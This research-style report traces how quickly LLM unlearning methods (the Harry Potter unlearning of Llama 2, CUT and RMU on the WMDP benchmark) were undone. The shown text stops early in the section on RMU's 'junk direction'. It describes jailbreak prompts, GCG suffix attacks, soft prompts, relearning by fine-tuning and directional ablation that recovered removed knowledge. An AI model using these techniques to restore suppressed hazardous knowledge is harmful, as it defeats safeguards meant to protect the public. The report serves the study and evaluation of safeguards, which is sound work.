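# How quickly LLM unlearning and tamper-resistance methods were undone

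## What unlearning promised, and how the time to a break is counted

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, some chosen knowledge. Interest in it grew out of privacy law, which lets people ask a company to erase their data. Researchers later applied it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, hoping to remove private details, copyrighted books, and knowledge that might help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network. Tamper resistance, a related property, is how well a safeguard survives deliberate changes to the model's weights or internal activations. Since 2023, researchers have steadily published methods for both, as well as ways to bring the knowledge back.

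### What a model holds, and what training changes

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, arranged in layers. As the model processes text, each layer uses its weights to compute intermediate values, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. The last layer scores every possible next word. Training repeatedly feeds the model text and adjusts the weights slightly so that the word that actually came next scores higher. After enough training, the model can complete a sentence with the year the World Health Organization began its work, although nobody programmed that year into it.

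*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field up to mid-2026, describes facts as spread over many parameters and entangled with other facts that use the same ones. There is therefore no separate record of a fact to delete, and an edit that weakens one piece of knowledge can damage unrelated knowledge.

Fine-tuning is continued training of a finished model on a comparatively small dataset. It changes the same weights by the same procedure as the original training, using a tiny fraction of the compute. It can teach a model something new, but it can also just change which of the things already in the weights appear in the model's output. Most of the dispute about unlearning concerns that second possibility. Developers fine-tune a model to stop it from giving certain answers, and an attacker can fine-tune it toward giving them again.

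The cleanest way to remove knowledge would be to take the offending texts out of the training data and train again from nothing. At the size of current models that costs too much to do for every deletion, so unlearning methods try to approximate the result. They start from two collections of text. The forget set stands for the knowledge to remove, and the retain set for the knowledge to keep. In the simplest family of methods, as Shankar and colleagues write it, the procedure looks for weights θ that minimise

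$$L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) - \lambda\, L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)$$

where each L is the model's prediction error on one of the two sets. The minus sign rewards the model for doing badly on the forget set, and λ fixes how much that counts. Set λ too high and general ability suffers; set it too low and the knowledge stays.

When unlearning is used for privacy, the forget set can be the exact records that someone wants removed. Hazardous knowledge is harder to unlearn because nobody can list every sentence that bears on it. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, therefore tried to unlearn a whole field of hazardous knowledge using only a limited sample of texts about it and none of the test questions.

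### Removing knowledge and declining to share it

Developers usually safeguard a chatbot with refusal training, fine-tuning the model on examples in which it declines harmful requests. The harmful knowledge remains in the weights, and a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around the refusal, can still bring it out. Li and colleagues argued that even a successful jailbreak of an unlearned model would gain nothing, because the model would lack the knowledge the attacker was after.

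Whether any method delivers this depends on what "unlearned" means, and the literature has used the word loosely. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, separate removing information from making it harder to access. Their test for removal is a thought experiment. Suppose that the World Health Organization had begun in 1949 and not in 1948, and that the model had learned the other date. If unlearning really removes the fact, the weights afterwards should not differ in any predictable way between the two cases. In symbols,

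$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$$

where Y is the true answer, θ the trained weights (which depend on Y), U the unlearning procedure, and I the mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The definition only works for facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

Nobody can compute this quantity for a real model, so researchers attack the model instead. If an attacker extracts the answer without having put it in, the information was still there. A failed attack proves much less, since a better one may exist. Deeb and Roger concede that safety doesn't strictly require removal, because it would be enough for the knowledge left in the weights to be sufficiently hard to reach. They ask for removal anyway because people have repeatedly overestimated how hard such knowledge is to reach.

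Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) recovered most of the supposedly removed abilities from unlearned models, and in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* they question whether unlearning has any real advantage over refusal training. Shankar and colleagues rank the possible outcomes of unlearning from weakest to strongest. Behavioral suppression only stops the model from giving the answers under ordinary prompts. Representation-level attenuation weakens the knowledge inside the model without eliminating it. True forgetting would make the model equivalent to one trained without the forget set. None of the methods they review achieves true forgetting, but that is a strict standard, and a method that falls short of it could still take an attacker considerable effort to undo.

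Recovery experiments also can't settle whether removing specific knowledge is enough to remove a dangerous capability. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, a position paper with contributors from universities and the UK's AI Security Institute, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) say that the changed system should neither exhibit nor retain what the forget set demonstrates, and that its unrelated abilities should stay intact. They think this goal is most attainable for privacy, where the target is a definite set of data points. It is harder for dangerous capabilities, they argue, because a capability can arise from a combination of harmless facts. A model that has lost one route to a dangerous chemical might work out another from the ordinary chemistry it kept, but removing that chemistry too would make the model useless to chemists.

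They add that removing knowledge can work against other safeguards. For example, a model without detailed knowledge of security flaws may not notice one in code it writes. They judge that existing methods typically mask capabilities, and that attempts up to early 2025 to make unlearning withstand retraining had reduced efficiency, stability or performance on harmless tasks. They conclude that unlearning can be only one component of a safety system.

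The paper reviews other people's experiments and reports no new ones, so the strength of its support varies by claim. Its claim about masking is based on published attacks, while its claim about recombination is an argument about what could happen. That argument would hold even if every attempt to recover the deleted facts failed.

### Who the attacker is

A threat model is a statement of what an attacker can do, and two of them matter here.

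In one situation, a provider serves a closed model, keeping the weights on its own machines while customers send prompts and get text back. Some providers also let customers fine-tune a private copy through the same interface, which could bring hazardous knowledge back. Li and colleagues designed their method, RMU, for this situation. They propose that the provider can unlearn after the customer's fine-tuning, immediately before the model goes into service. They also suggest that the provider keep the unrestricted model for vetted users such as virologists and security professionals.

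In the other case, the adversary has the weights. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and alter. Its developer can't protect it further after release, while an attacker can retrain it, inspect its activations and remove parts of it as often as patience and computing budget allow.

Li and colleagues placed fine-tuning after unlearning outside their threat model, though they tested it in an appendix, and wrote that their work does not address relearning in open models. For those models, they claimed only that unlearning before release would keep people from misusing the model as released. Barez and colleagues count relearning as a danger for closed models too, wherever customers may fine-tune them. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, since it depends on whether the provider actually repeats the unlearning step after each fine-tuning.

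Most published evaluations assume an attacker who can only send prompts. Shankar and colleagues object that this understates the threat in most real deployments. I see no good answer to their objection when the model has hazardous knowledge and its weights are public.

### Measuring what comes back

The common benchmark is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry that Li and colleagues published with RMU. Each question has four options, so blind guessing scores 25% on average. The model's answer is the letter from A to D to which it assigns the highest probability. On this measure, a method succeeds if it lowers accuracy to about 25% while barely changing the score on a general academic test, usually MMLU.

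The questions cover material that is close to hazardous knowledge or part of it, but leave out the most sensitive material. To check whether they were a good proxy, Li and colleagues used 122 biosecurity questions that they had judged too sensitive to publish. One model scored about as well on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. This is decent support for the proxy in biology, though it comes from a single model.

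They treat a low score as stronger evidence than a high one. A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, while a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan. The inference from a low score is disputed for unlearned models, because a model can score 25% whether its knowledge has been removed or only suppressed. A score far below 25% would suggest that some knowledge remains, since a model must still distinguish the right answers to avoid them consistently.

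To compare attacks on different models, one needs the share of the lost accuracy that an attack restores. This is the recovery fraction:

$$\text{recovery fraction} = \frac{\text{accuracy after attack} - \text{accuracy after unlearning}}{\text{original accuracy} - \text{accuracy after unlearning}}$$

Suppose a hypothetical model scores 65% before unlearning, 30% after it, and 58% after an attack. Unlearning removed 35 points and the attack restored 28, so the recovery fraction is 28/35, or 80%. If the attack had restored nothing, the fraction would be 0%.

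Deeb and Roger report a different ratio, the recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy after their attack divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. It was at least 88% for every method they tested that kept general performance nearly intact. If retraining left the original model in the invented example at 65%, the recovery rate would be 58/65, or 89%, compared with a recovery fraction of 80%. The gap is wider for weak attacks. An attack that achieved nothing would have a recovery fraction of 0% but a recovery rate of 30/65, or 46%.

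The recovery fraction can be misleading when unlearning removed little accuracy. If it removed only five points, an attack that restores two of them scores 40%, though two points may be noise. Deeb and Roger put the uncertainty of their accuracies, averaged over two runs with 157 test questions each, at up to about 5.5 points. In the earlier invented example, an error of that size in the accuracy after the attack would shift the recovery fraction by about 16 percentage points. The fraction also doesn't show whether an attack uncovered old knowledge or taught the model afresh, which is why Deeb and Roger retrain on some facts and test on others.

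Four kinds of attack recur in the cases:

- Fine-tuning, in the narrow sense of an attack, continues the model's training on material that need not concern the removed subject at all.
- Relearning on related text trains the unlearned model on passages close to the forget set until the removed knowledge returns.
- Directional ablation, also called orthogonalization, removes one direction from the model's activations or weights, in the hope that the unlearning effect depends on it.
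- Probing trains a simple classifier, often a linear probe, on the activations to test whether they still carry the answer.

A probe's failure to detect information is weak evidence that unlearning removed it. Deeb and Roger point out that probes on RMU models do not reach high accuracy, even though jailbreaks still work on them. Information can remain in the weights without appearing in the activations the probe reads.

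### Counting the days

The lag of a break is the number of days between the first public version of a method and the first public version of the work that undid it. The count usually starts with the method's preprint, a paper posted online before peer review, and does not restart if a conference accepts the paper months later.

The time to a break can be counted to three different events. A self-reported break is a failure described in the method's own paper. The first outside demonstration is the earliest public evidence of failure from anyone else, even if it covers only one model and one attack. The first full study tests the method systematically and reports how much knowledge came back. Suppose a team posts a method on 1 March and admits in the same paper that retraining on hazardous text defeats it. On 1 May a blog post shows that editing the activations also defeats it, and on 1 September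 another group publishes experiments with several attacks. The lags are 0, 61 and 184 days. Reporting only the 184-day lag would hide the team's own disclosure, and reporting only the 0-day lag would make an admitted limit look like a refutation.

Each lag must also be reported with the specific claim that was refuted, because a method can fail against fine-tuning and still hold against prompts. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li and colleagues claim that customers of a closed model cannot extract the unlearned knowledge, and retraining downloaded weights cannot refute that. But they also took the failure of linear probes as a sign that RMU does more than mask the information, and a successful retraining experiment is evidence against that.

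A short lag is firmer evidence than a long one, because it proves that a break was possible by a certain date, whereas a long lag may only mean that few people tried. A method can stay unbroken for years simply because nobody outside the original team has the weights to attack. Deeb and Roger therefore ask authors to release their code and unlearned models, as Li and colleagues did.

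## The Harry Potter model and the eight tests that followed it

In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) described what they believed to be the first effective unlearning technique for generative language models. The two Microsoft researchers tried to make the chat version of Llama 2, an open-weight model with seven billion parameters, forget the Harry Potter novels. Meta had spent more than 184,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single graphics processor) training the original model, while the unlearning took about one GPU-hour. They wrote, "we effectively erase the model's ability to generate or recall Harry Potter-related content", and posted the resulting model online for anyone to attack.

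### How the method works

Simply penalising correct predictions on the forget set gave poor results in their trials. Most words in a novel can be predicted from ordinary English without knowing the plot. If a passage reads "Hello. My name is Harry", a penalty on the last word mainly damages the model's ability to handle the phrase "my name is". Where a prediction depends on knowledge of the books, the penalty may only push the model to another correct answer. For example, a model penalised for naming Ron as Harry's best friend may name Hermione instead.

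Eldan and Russinovich therefore looked for replacement words to train the model towards. For every token (a word or part of one) in the books, they wanted to know what a model that had never been trained on the books would predict.

To estimate this, they trained a copy of the model further on the books. This reinforced model turns to Harry Potter with hardly any cue, and completes "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione. A token whose score rises between the original and the reinforced model is probably specific to the books, so they lowered the scores of such tokens:

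$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{baseline}} - \alpha\,\text{ReLU}(v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{baseline}})$$

Each v is the list of a model's scores for all possible next tokens, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and α, set to 5 in the paper, controls the strength of the correction. In an invented example, the original model scores "Ron" at 10 and "the" at 8, and the reinforced model scores them at 12 and 8. The correction lowers "Ron" to 10 − 5 × 2 = 0 and leaves "the" at 8, so "the" now has the higher score.

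The subtraction fails in some cases. If the reinforced model has learned that Hermione fits a scene better than Ron, Ron's score doesn't rise and "Ron" remains the top prediction. When the original model is already almost certain of the answer, more training barely changes its scores.

For those cases they used a dictionary of about 1,500 terms. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, went through passages of the books, listed expressions peculiar to them, and proposed a generic substitute for each, such as "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts" and "Skyball" for "Quidditch". The original Llama model's predictions on the translated text served as the starting scores for the subtraction. A model trained on the result could learn that Harry introduces himself as Jon. To limit this, they left repeated mentions of a term out of the training and lowered the scores of substitute names that had already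 appeared.

In the last step, they fine-tuned the original model on the untranslated books, with the generic words as the correct answers. Given a real passage that mentions Ron and Hermione, the model is trained towards predicting "Jack" where the book has "Harry". They wanted to break the link between Harry Potter and magic, not just rename him, since anyone could reverse a renaming. But the model is trained only to predict next words in passages from or about the books, so it can learn to continue such passages blandly without losing the facts.

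### The score and the caveats

"Who's Harry Potter?" mainly measured unlearning with a Familiarity score, based on 300 prompts that GPT-4 had written from passages of the books. GPT-4 also graded the model's completions. A completion scored 1 if it contained a name or detail unique to the series, 0.2 if it only resembled the series in a general way (for example, by mentioning wizards when the prompt had not), and 0 otherwise. The average fell from 0.290 to 0.007 over 120 training steps. A second measure used 30 prompts and added up the probability that the model gave to book-specific next words. This total fell from 0.244 to 0.006. No score on seven general benchmarks dropped by more than 2.6 percentage points.

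Eldan and Russinovich reported that a few prompts still produced leaks, which they described as Wikipedia-level knowledge. When asked for famous fictional schools, the model named Hogwarts but placed it in a "Harry Hex" series by another author. They suspected that these remnants came from training data about films, merchandise and theme parks, which their forget set did not cover. They also warned that tests made of prompts could miss more adversarial ways of extracting information, and compared checking an unlearned model to jailbreaking. They expected non-fiction to be harder to unlearn, since textbooks have fewer distinctive names to replace and more ideas. This matters because most hazardous knowledge is the kind found in textbooks.

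So the paper reports a small break of its own method. The claim in its abstract is stronger than the one in its conclusion, and outsiders tested the abstract's claim about recall.

### What came out on asking

The earliest outside evidence appeared in the same month. In *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023) introduced a tool for guessing whether a text was in a model's training data. It checks the words to which the model assigns the lowest probability, on the theory that a text from the training data will contain few very improbable words. They ran it on the original and the unlearned Llama and picked out the passages where the two gave similar results, which suggested that unlearning had not worked on those passages.

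This flagged 188 of roughly 1,000 passages from the first four books. When prompted with the opening of each flagged passage, the unlearned model produced 10 continuations that GPT-4 judged very close to the real story. It also answered some trivia questions correctly, including the name of Hagrid's giant spider. Several of its other answers gave a true fact but a false source. For example, the model attributed the spell "Alohomora" to a "Magic for Good" series by an invented or misplaced author, but correctly said that it unlocks doors.

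Those answers fit the training well, since it had taught the model to avoid the name of the series but left the related facts in place. The evidence is still thin, because Shi and colleagues searched for the worst passages and drew 20 samples for each. Some of their questions are also guessable (a dragon guards the treasure), though "Aragog" is not an answer a model would guess. Eldan and Russinovich had posted their paper on 3 October 2023, so this first outside demonstration came at most 28 days later.

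Others got similar results in the following months. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, altered the numerical form in which a prompt enters the network and extracted significantly more from the model than direct questions did. Shostack (2024), in *The Boy Who Survived*, got the model to leak with a 2019 iMac and ten plain prompts, typed before he had read the original paper in full. Two of the ten responses mentioned Harry Potter by name, and one of these correctly explained the word "muggle" but credited the books to Terry Pratchett. Ten prompts are too few to estimate how often the model leaks, but they show that a leak took little effort, and Shostack reasonably called the claim of erasure overbroad.

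### The eight tests

*Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024) was the first full study, published on 26 February 2024, 146 days after the method. Lynch, Guo and colleagues listed 17 earlier works and found that none had tried other languages or jailbreak prompts on an unlearned model, and only one had tried retraining it. They then ran eight tests on the Harry Potter model, using the original Llama for comparison.

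Lynch and colleagues first computed Familiarity themselves. The unlearned model scored 0.09, which was 77% below the original. By Eldan and Russinovich's figures, the score fell almost 98%, to less than a tenth of what Lynch and colleagues found. Neither paper explains the difference. Grading may account for part of it, because Lynch and colleagues used a newer version of GPT-4 as the grader, and Eldan and Russinovich had found GPT-4 inaccurate enough at this task that they checked the final completions by hand.

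The model did well on two tests. In the first, Lynch and colleagues translated the prompts into Spanish and Russian, and the model remained less familiar with the books than the original Llama. They called this meaningful but limited evidence, because the original also did badly in those languages. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) gives contrary examples, in which the model correctly identified Harry, Dumbledore and Snape when asked plain questions in Russian. The two findings are compatible, since a model can do worse on average over many story completions and still answer the easiest questions. In the second test, Lynch and colleagues instructed the original Llama to behave as if it knew nothing about Harry Potter. This lowered its Familiarity, but not as much as unlearning had.

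Three tests tried to raise Familiarity again:

- Two jailbreak prompts, one of which invoked a grandmother who used to read the books aloud, raised it modestly.
- Putting the opening lines of the first book or a summary of the series into the prompt also raised it. The summaries were meant not to contain the answers, and the grader counted only references that were absent from the prompt.
- Relearning had the largest effect. Lynch and colleagues fine-tuned the model on excerpts from the first three books, using a single graphics processor. With 8,000 sentences, about a tenth of the series, the unlearned model came close to the original Llama's starting score. They also tried 800 sentences, about 1%.

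The relearning result is hard to interpret. The unlearned model still scored lower than the original model trained on the same excerpts, and some of its improvement may have been new learning rather than recovered knowledge. New learning may also explain part of the results in later experiments where relearning brought back text from the novels.

The trivia test avoids that difficulty because it involves no training. Lynch and colleagues suspected that Familiarity favored the method too much, since a high score requires vocabulary that the model had learned to avoid. They had GPT-4 produce 1,239 trivia questions and asked them in two formats. The unlearned model's gap with the original shrank greatly when it chose between two answers, and it did slightly better than the original when it answered in its own words.

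Choosing between A and B requires no Harry Potter words, which could explain the first result but not the second, where the model gave answers such as "Hedwig" that the training had discouraged. A more likely explanation is that Eldan and Russinovich had trained the model on continuing prose, and the effect carried over poorly to answering questions. This test contradicts their claim that the model could no longer recall the books.

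Lynch and colleagues then trained probes on the activations to pick the right answer to the two-choice questions. On easy questions, where the wrong option was less plausible, the probes were as accurate on the unlearned model as on the original, and more accurate than the original model's own answers. On hard questions, probes trained with labelled answers showed a noticeable but fairly small gap between the two models, and those trained without labels gave erratic results. The results on easy questions are limited evidence of retained knowledge, because a model never trained on the books might reject some of the wrong options from general knowledge. Testing such a model as a control would have shown how much this mattered. The free-form answers are still better evidence that the unlearned model retained facts from the books.

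The last test looked for damage to neighbouring subjects, using about 50 prompts in each of five areas. Familiarity fell in four of them, including English mythology and the production of the Harry Potter films. The films are debatable, since someone removing Harry Potter from a model may want them gone too. The loss of mythology is clearly collateral damage, and the general benchmarks had not detected it. Eldan and Russinovich had foreseen that the method might remove more than its target and assumed that further fine-tuning would restore the rest. If the lost material is closely related to the books, that fine-tuning could also bring back some of the knowledge that was meant to be removed.

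Unlearning had made the model worse at writing Harry Potter text under ordinary prompts, by every Familiarity measure computed, but it could still answer questions about the books as well as before. A low score on the original paper's prompts therefore did not prove that the knowledge had been removed. Later evaluations took this into account. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) adapts some of the eight tests for attackers who can only send prompts, and *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) reports both the usual accuracy and the highest accuracy achieved by any of a varied set of jailbreaks.

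## RMU: how it removes hazardous knowledge, and what its authors tested

Eldan and Russinovich had expected non-fiction to be harder to unlearn than a series of novels. In March 2024, five months after their paper, Li and colleagues posted the WMDP benchmark together with CUT, a method for unlearning knowledge of biosecurity and cybersecurity. In a later revision they replaced CUT with RMU and reduced the benchmark from 4,157 questions to 3,668, so scores from the two versions are not strictly comparable. They had made the change by the summer of 2024, when *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an informal research note, examined the released RMU model.

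### Measuring hazardous knowledge without publishing it

In October 2023 a White House executive order called for research into whether AI could help people develop biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons. Governments and AI companies were already building tests for this but kept them private. Each test also covered only a few routes to harm, so a model that did badly on it could still be useful for other routes. Li and colleagues also wanted a public test that outside researchers could use to develop safeguards.

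A public test of dangerous knowledge could itself spread that knowledge. The WMDP Benchmark therefore sorts knowledge into three levels: general science worth keeping, directly hazardous information, and a level in between. All its questions come from the middle level, and each covers a precursor to hazardous knowledge, a component of it, or something closely related. A cyberweapon, for instance, needs several working parts, so a question can test knowledge of one part without describing the weapon. In chemistry, where the danger varies widely within a single topic, the questions are close to the boundary of the sensitive material. The researchers hypothesized that removing the middle level would also remove much of the hazardous level.

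Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions from threat models, outlines of the stages an attacker must complete. The cybersecurity outline covers everything from gathering information about a target to keeping control of a compromised machine, with most weight on finding weaknesses and turning them into working attacks, since that stage usually takes the most skill. At least two experts from different organizations checked every question, and the team dropped any that an expert flagged as sensitive. Two more experts screened each biology and chemistry question, and outside lawyers helped assess the whole set against US export controls. The questions cost more than $200,000 to develop.

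Li and colleagues acknowledge several limits of the WMDP scores. Many of the biology questions came from open-access papers that were probably in the models' training data, so a correct answer may reflect memorisation more than understanding. A multiple-choice test can't show whether a model would give useful help during a real project. The questions also stay fixed while threats change. Li and colleagues warn that relying on WMDP alone could create a false sense of safety.

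The WMDP paper also responds to the objection that the real obstacle to a biological weapon is getting materials and equipment. It argues that laboratory automation and outsourcing may lower that obstacle, and that some kinds of knowledge help people get around it. This is a reasonable case for measuring knowledge, but it doesn't establish that a model with a low WMDP score would be less useful to an attacker.

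RMU's developers used the chemistry questions only for measurement. They were unsure that unlearning chemistry would reduce risk enough to justify the damage to a model's general abilities.

### The two terms of the loss

The simplest unlearning methods penalise the model's predictions on the forget set. RMU works further upstream, on the activations at one fairly early layer. Before training starts, it draws a random vector u, a list of numbers as long as the layer's activation, and scales it to length 1. This vector stays the same throughout. The forget term then pushes the activation of every token of hazardous text towards a multiple of it:

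$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x}\lVert h_\theta(t) - c\,u\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $h_\theta(t)$ is the activation that the model in training produces for token t, |x| is the number of tokens in the text x, and c sets how far out the target lies. The retain term holds activations on other text close to $h_0(t)$, the ones the original model produced:

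$$L_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_{\text{retain}}}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x}\lVert h_\theta(t) - h_0(t)\rVert^2\right]$$

Training minimises the sum

$$L = L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{retain}}$$

where α controls how strictly the model must preserve its old activations.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, with u = (0.6, 0.8) and c = 10. The target is then (6, 8). A hazardous token whose activation starts at (1, 2) contributes 5² + 6² = 61 to the forget term, and training can reduce this to 1 by moving the activation to (5, 8). If α is 100, shifting the activation of an ordinary token by a distance of 0.5 adds 25 to the loss. The loss is therefore lowest when the model moves activations a long way on hazardous text and hardly at all on anything else.

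Li and colleagues found that they could compute the loss at a single layer and update only that layer and the two before it, which saves memory on large models. To unlearn both subjects, they alternated between biology and cybersecurity updates. The forget sets were biology papers and technical passages on offensive security. They did not train on any test questions, but the biology papers included some that the team had used to write those questions. The benchmark is therefore a somewhat easier test of unlearning a whole field than one with questions drawn from unrelated papers.

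Li and colleagues observed that enlarging the activations in earlier layers makes them hard for later layers to process, which would explain why an arbitrary vector stops a model from answering. Dang, Pham and colleagues give a more formal account in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025). In the ideal case, every hazardous token ends up with nearly the same activation, cu plus a small error, so the later layers receive almost no information about which text the model is reading, and the next-word scores become partly random. To check this, the researchers had an RMU model generate 30 tokens for each of 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions. Its top next-word scores tended to be lower than the original model's, a sign of lower confidence.

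They also found that the forget term fails to converge if activations at the chosen layer are already longer than c. This makes ordinary RMU less effective in the middle and later layers, so they proposed a variant that adjusts c to the size of the activations.

*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* compared the released RMU model with the original model on hazardous prompts. The two models' activations diverged sharply at the layer that the training had targeted, and the RMU model produced blank lines and broken phrases. This failure doesn't look like ignorance, since a model that had never learned the subject would presumably write fluently, either giving a wrong answer or admitting that it didn't know.

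CUT, the forerunner, used a direction that was supposed to mean something. For a list of subject keywords, Li and colleagues took the activations from a prompt that cast the model as a novice and subtracted those from a prompt that cast it as an expert:

$$v = h_{\text{novice}} - h_{\text{expert}}$$

Training then pushed activations on the forget set along v, to make the model handle hazardous text as a novice would. RMU did about as well with a vector that has no meaning. This suggests that most of the effect in both methods came from disrupting the activations, not from the meaning of the vector, though the results can't be compared closely because the question set changed.

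### What happened to the scores

Li and colleagues applied CUT to two open-weight chat models, Zephyr-7B and the larger Yi-34B. They later added a third, Mixtral-8x7B, for RMU. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers before and after unlearning.

| Version, method and model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, CUT, Zephyr-7B | 65.5 → 29.3 | 42.9 → 24.9 | 58.5 → 57.0 |
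| First version, CUT, Yi-34B | 76.3 → 30.9 | 45.8 → 29.2 | 72.9 → 69.0 |
| Revision, RMU, Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Revision, RMU, Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Revision, RMU, Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

Zephyr lost 36 points in biology and 18 in cybersecurity under CUT, but only 1.5 in general knowledge. Li and colleagues describe the RMU scores for Zephyr and Yi as nearly random. That is about right for cybersecurity, but 31.2% in biology is still six points above guessing.

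Three earlier unlearning methods did much worse than RMU on Zephyr. LLMU left the biology score at 59.5% and cut the MMLU score to 44.7%. SCRUB and SSD lowered biology further, to 43.8% and 50.2%, but also seriously damaged general knowledge. On MT-Bench, a conversation test graded by GPT-4, LLMU scored 1.00, the lowest possible mark, and SCRUB scored 1.43, compared with 7.10 for RMU. The comparison slightly favors RMU because SCRUB and SSD were developed for image classifiers. Li and colleagues also note that SCRUB does poorly when most of the relevant training examples are missing, as they were here.

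The MMLU average also obscures damage to knowledge close to the target, because MMLU covers dozens of subjects and a model can lose one entirely without changing the average much. In the first version, Zephyr's score fell from 52.4% to 22.9% in virology, which is no better than guessing, and from 63% to 50% in computer security. Its college biology score barely changed. The larger Yi model dropped from 84% to 46% in computer security. The virology and computer security questions cover introductory topics that a medical student or a network administrator would need. The team had not tried to remove chemistry knowledge, and chemistry scores fell by only about four points in each model.

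A side experiment with law textbooks showed the same problem in a harmless field. On the two law subjects meant for removal, RMU lowered accuracy from 56.7% to 27.8%. It also lowered accuracy on jurisprudence, which the team wanted to keep, from 71.3% to 37.0%.

Li and colleagues attribute the imprecision to the retain set, which consisted of general Wikipedia text. Because it included no harmless virology, the loss did not penalize RMU for removing that knowledge. They had compiled retain sets of ordinary biology and computing text, but RMU worked better without them. Their explanation was that retain text too similar to the forget set could make the model relearn what it was supposed to lose. If harmless text from a related subject could do that during unlearning, it might also do so if someone else later trained the model on it.

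### Probes and an automated jailbreak

Li and colleagues based their claim that the knowledge was irrecoverable on two experiments. In the first, they trained linear probes on the activations at every layer of the unlearned models to pick the right answer out of four. They used half of the questions for training and the other half for testing. The probes scored only slightly better than chance.

The RMU paper's conclusion that the method does more than mask the information is stronger than the experiment supports. RMU trains the model to move its activations on hazardous text to roughly one point from the target layer onward, so a probe would do badly there even if the weights still held all the knowledge. Before the target layer, the model has barely processed the question, so a probe might fail on the original model too. The researchers themselves wrote later in the paper that RMU "perhaps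 obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", because the training changes only three layers.

The second experiment used Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an automated attack that adds a string of tokens to a prompt and keeps swapping them until the model begins the answer the attacker wants. It chooses each swap using the gradient, a calculation of how the result would change if a token changed. Li and colleagues took one biology prompt and one cybersecurity prompt, reworded so that the original Yi-34B refused to answer. GCG overcame the original model's refusal in fewer than 50 steps. The unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on a single high-end graphics processor. The paper's first version reports these results for CUT, and the revision gives the same step counts for RMU.

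GCG needs the model's weights, so the test gave the attacker more access than a customer of a closed model would have. But the test covered only two prompts on one model, and Li and colleagues call it qualitative.

Dang and colleagues argue that GCG fails against RMU because it has almost no gradient to follow. If hazardous prompts all lead to nearly the same activation, swapping a token hardly affects anything after that layer, so the gradient with respect to the token is close to zero and GCG picks replacements almost at random. They present this as a strength of RMU, since it makes attacks harder. Their derivation assumes that unlearning has moved every hazardous token's activation almost exactly to the target, which a real model only approximates. But if they are right, GCG's failure doesn't show that the knowledge is gone, because GCG would also fail if the knowledge were still there,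 and an attack that doesn't depend on those gradients might reach it.

People outside the WMDP team used directional ablation to restore part of the lost accuracy. A member of the team then commented on *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* that the WMDP paper had examined only probing and GCG because it focused on closed models. The commenter was no longer sure whether RMU should count as an unlearning method.

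For closed models, Li and colleagues proposed unlearning after each customer's fine-tuning, but neither experiment tests this defense. It may well work, since RMU takes little compute and works on ordinary models, but a model freshly trained on hazardous material could be a harder case.

### The break in the paper's own appendix

Li and colleagues also tested CUT against an attacker who has the model's weights. They applied it to Mistral-7B, the model from which Zephyr was made, because Zephyr's chat training made it hard to fine-tune on plain text. They then trained the unlearned model on cybersecurity text until its error stopped falling, and its performance on the WMDP cybersecurity questions came back. They concluded that CUT could not prevent this and did not mitigate the risks from open-weight models, and they asked others to work on the problem.

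The appendix contradicts itself about which text the team used. The experiment description names the cybersecurity retain set, but the chart caption names the forget set. The retain set covered ordinary computing topics such as databases and operating systems, which would have taught the model little about attacking computers. If training on it restored the score, most of the knowledge must have survived in the weights. The forget set covered the material that unlearning was meant to remove, so part of the gain could have been new learning. Using the retain set would fit the team's worry that retain text similar to the forget set makes a model relearn, but the paper doesn't resolve the contradiction.

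Either version of the experiment counts as a break by an attacker who can fine-tune the weights. The test covered one model and one subject, and it used CUT, not the better-known RMU. The paper reported the result in its first version, so the lag between publication and this break is zero days. The result doesn't affect the paper's claim about closed models, but it undercuts the broader statement that the unlearned knowledge was irrecoverable. After the directional ablation results came out, the team cited this chart as proof that they had acknowledged the weakness in the original paper.

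## How RMU was undone within seven months

On 23 July 2024, about 140 days after the WMDP paper, Andy Arditi and Bilal Chughtai posted *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*. They called it an informal note on a few days' exploration. Most of the 140 days must therefore have passed before they started, so the lag is weak evidence of how hard RMU was to undo.

### The junk direction

Arditi and Chughtai compared the activations of the released Zephyr RMU model with those of the original. They concluded that RMU adds one large "junk" vector when the text looks hazardous and otherwise does almost nothing.

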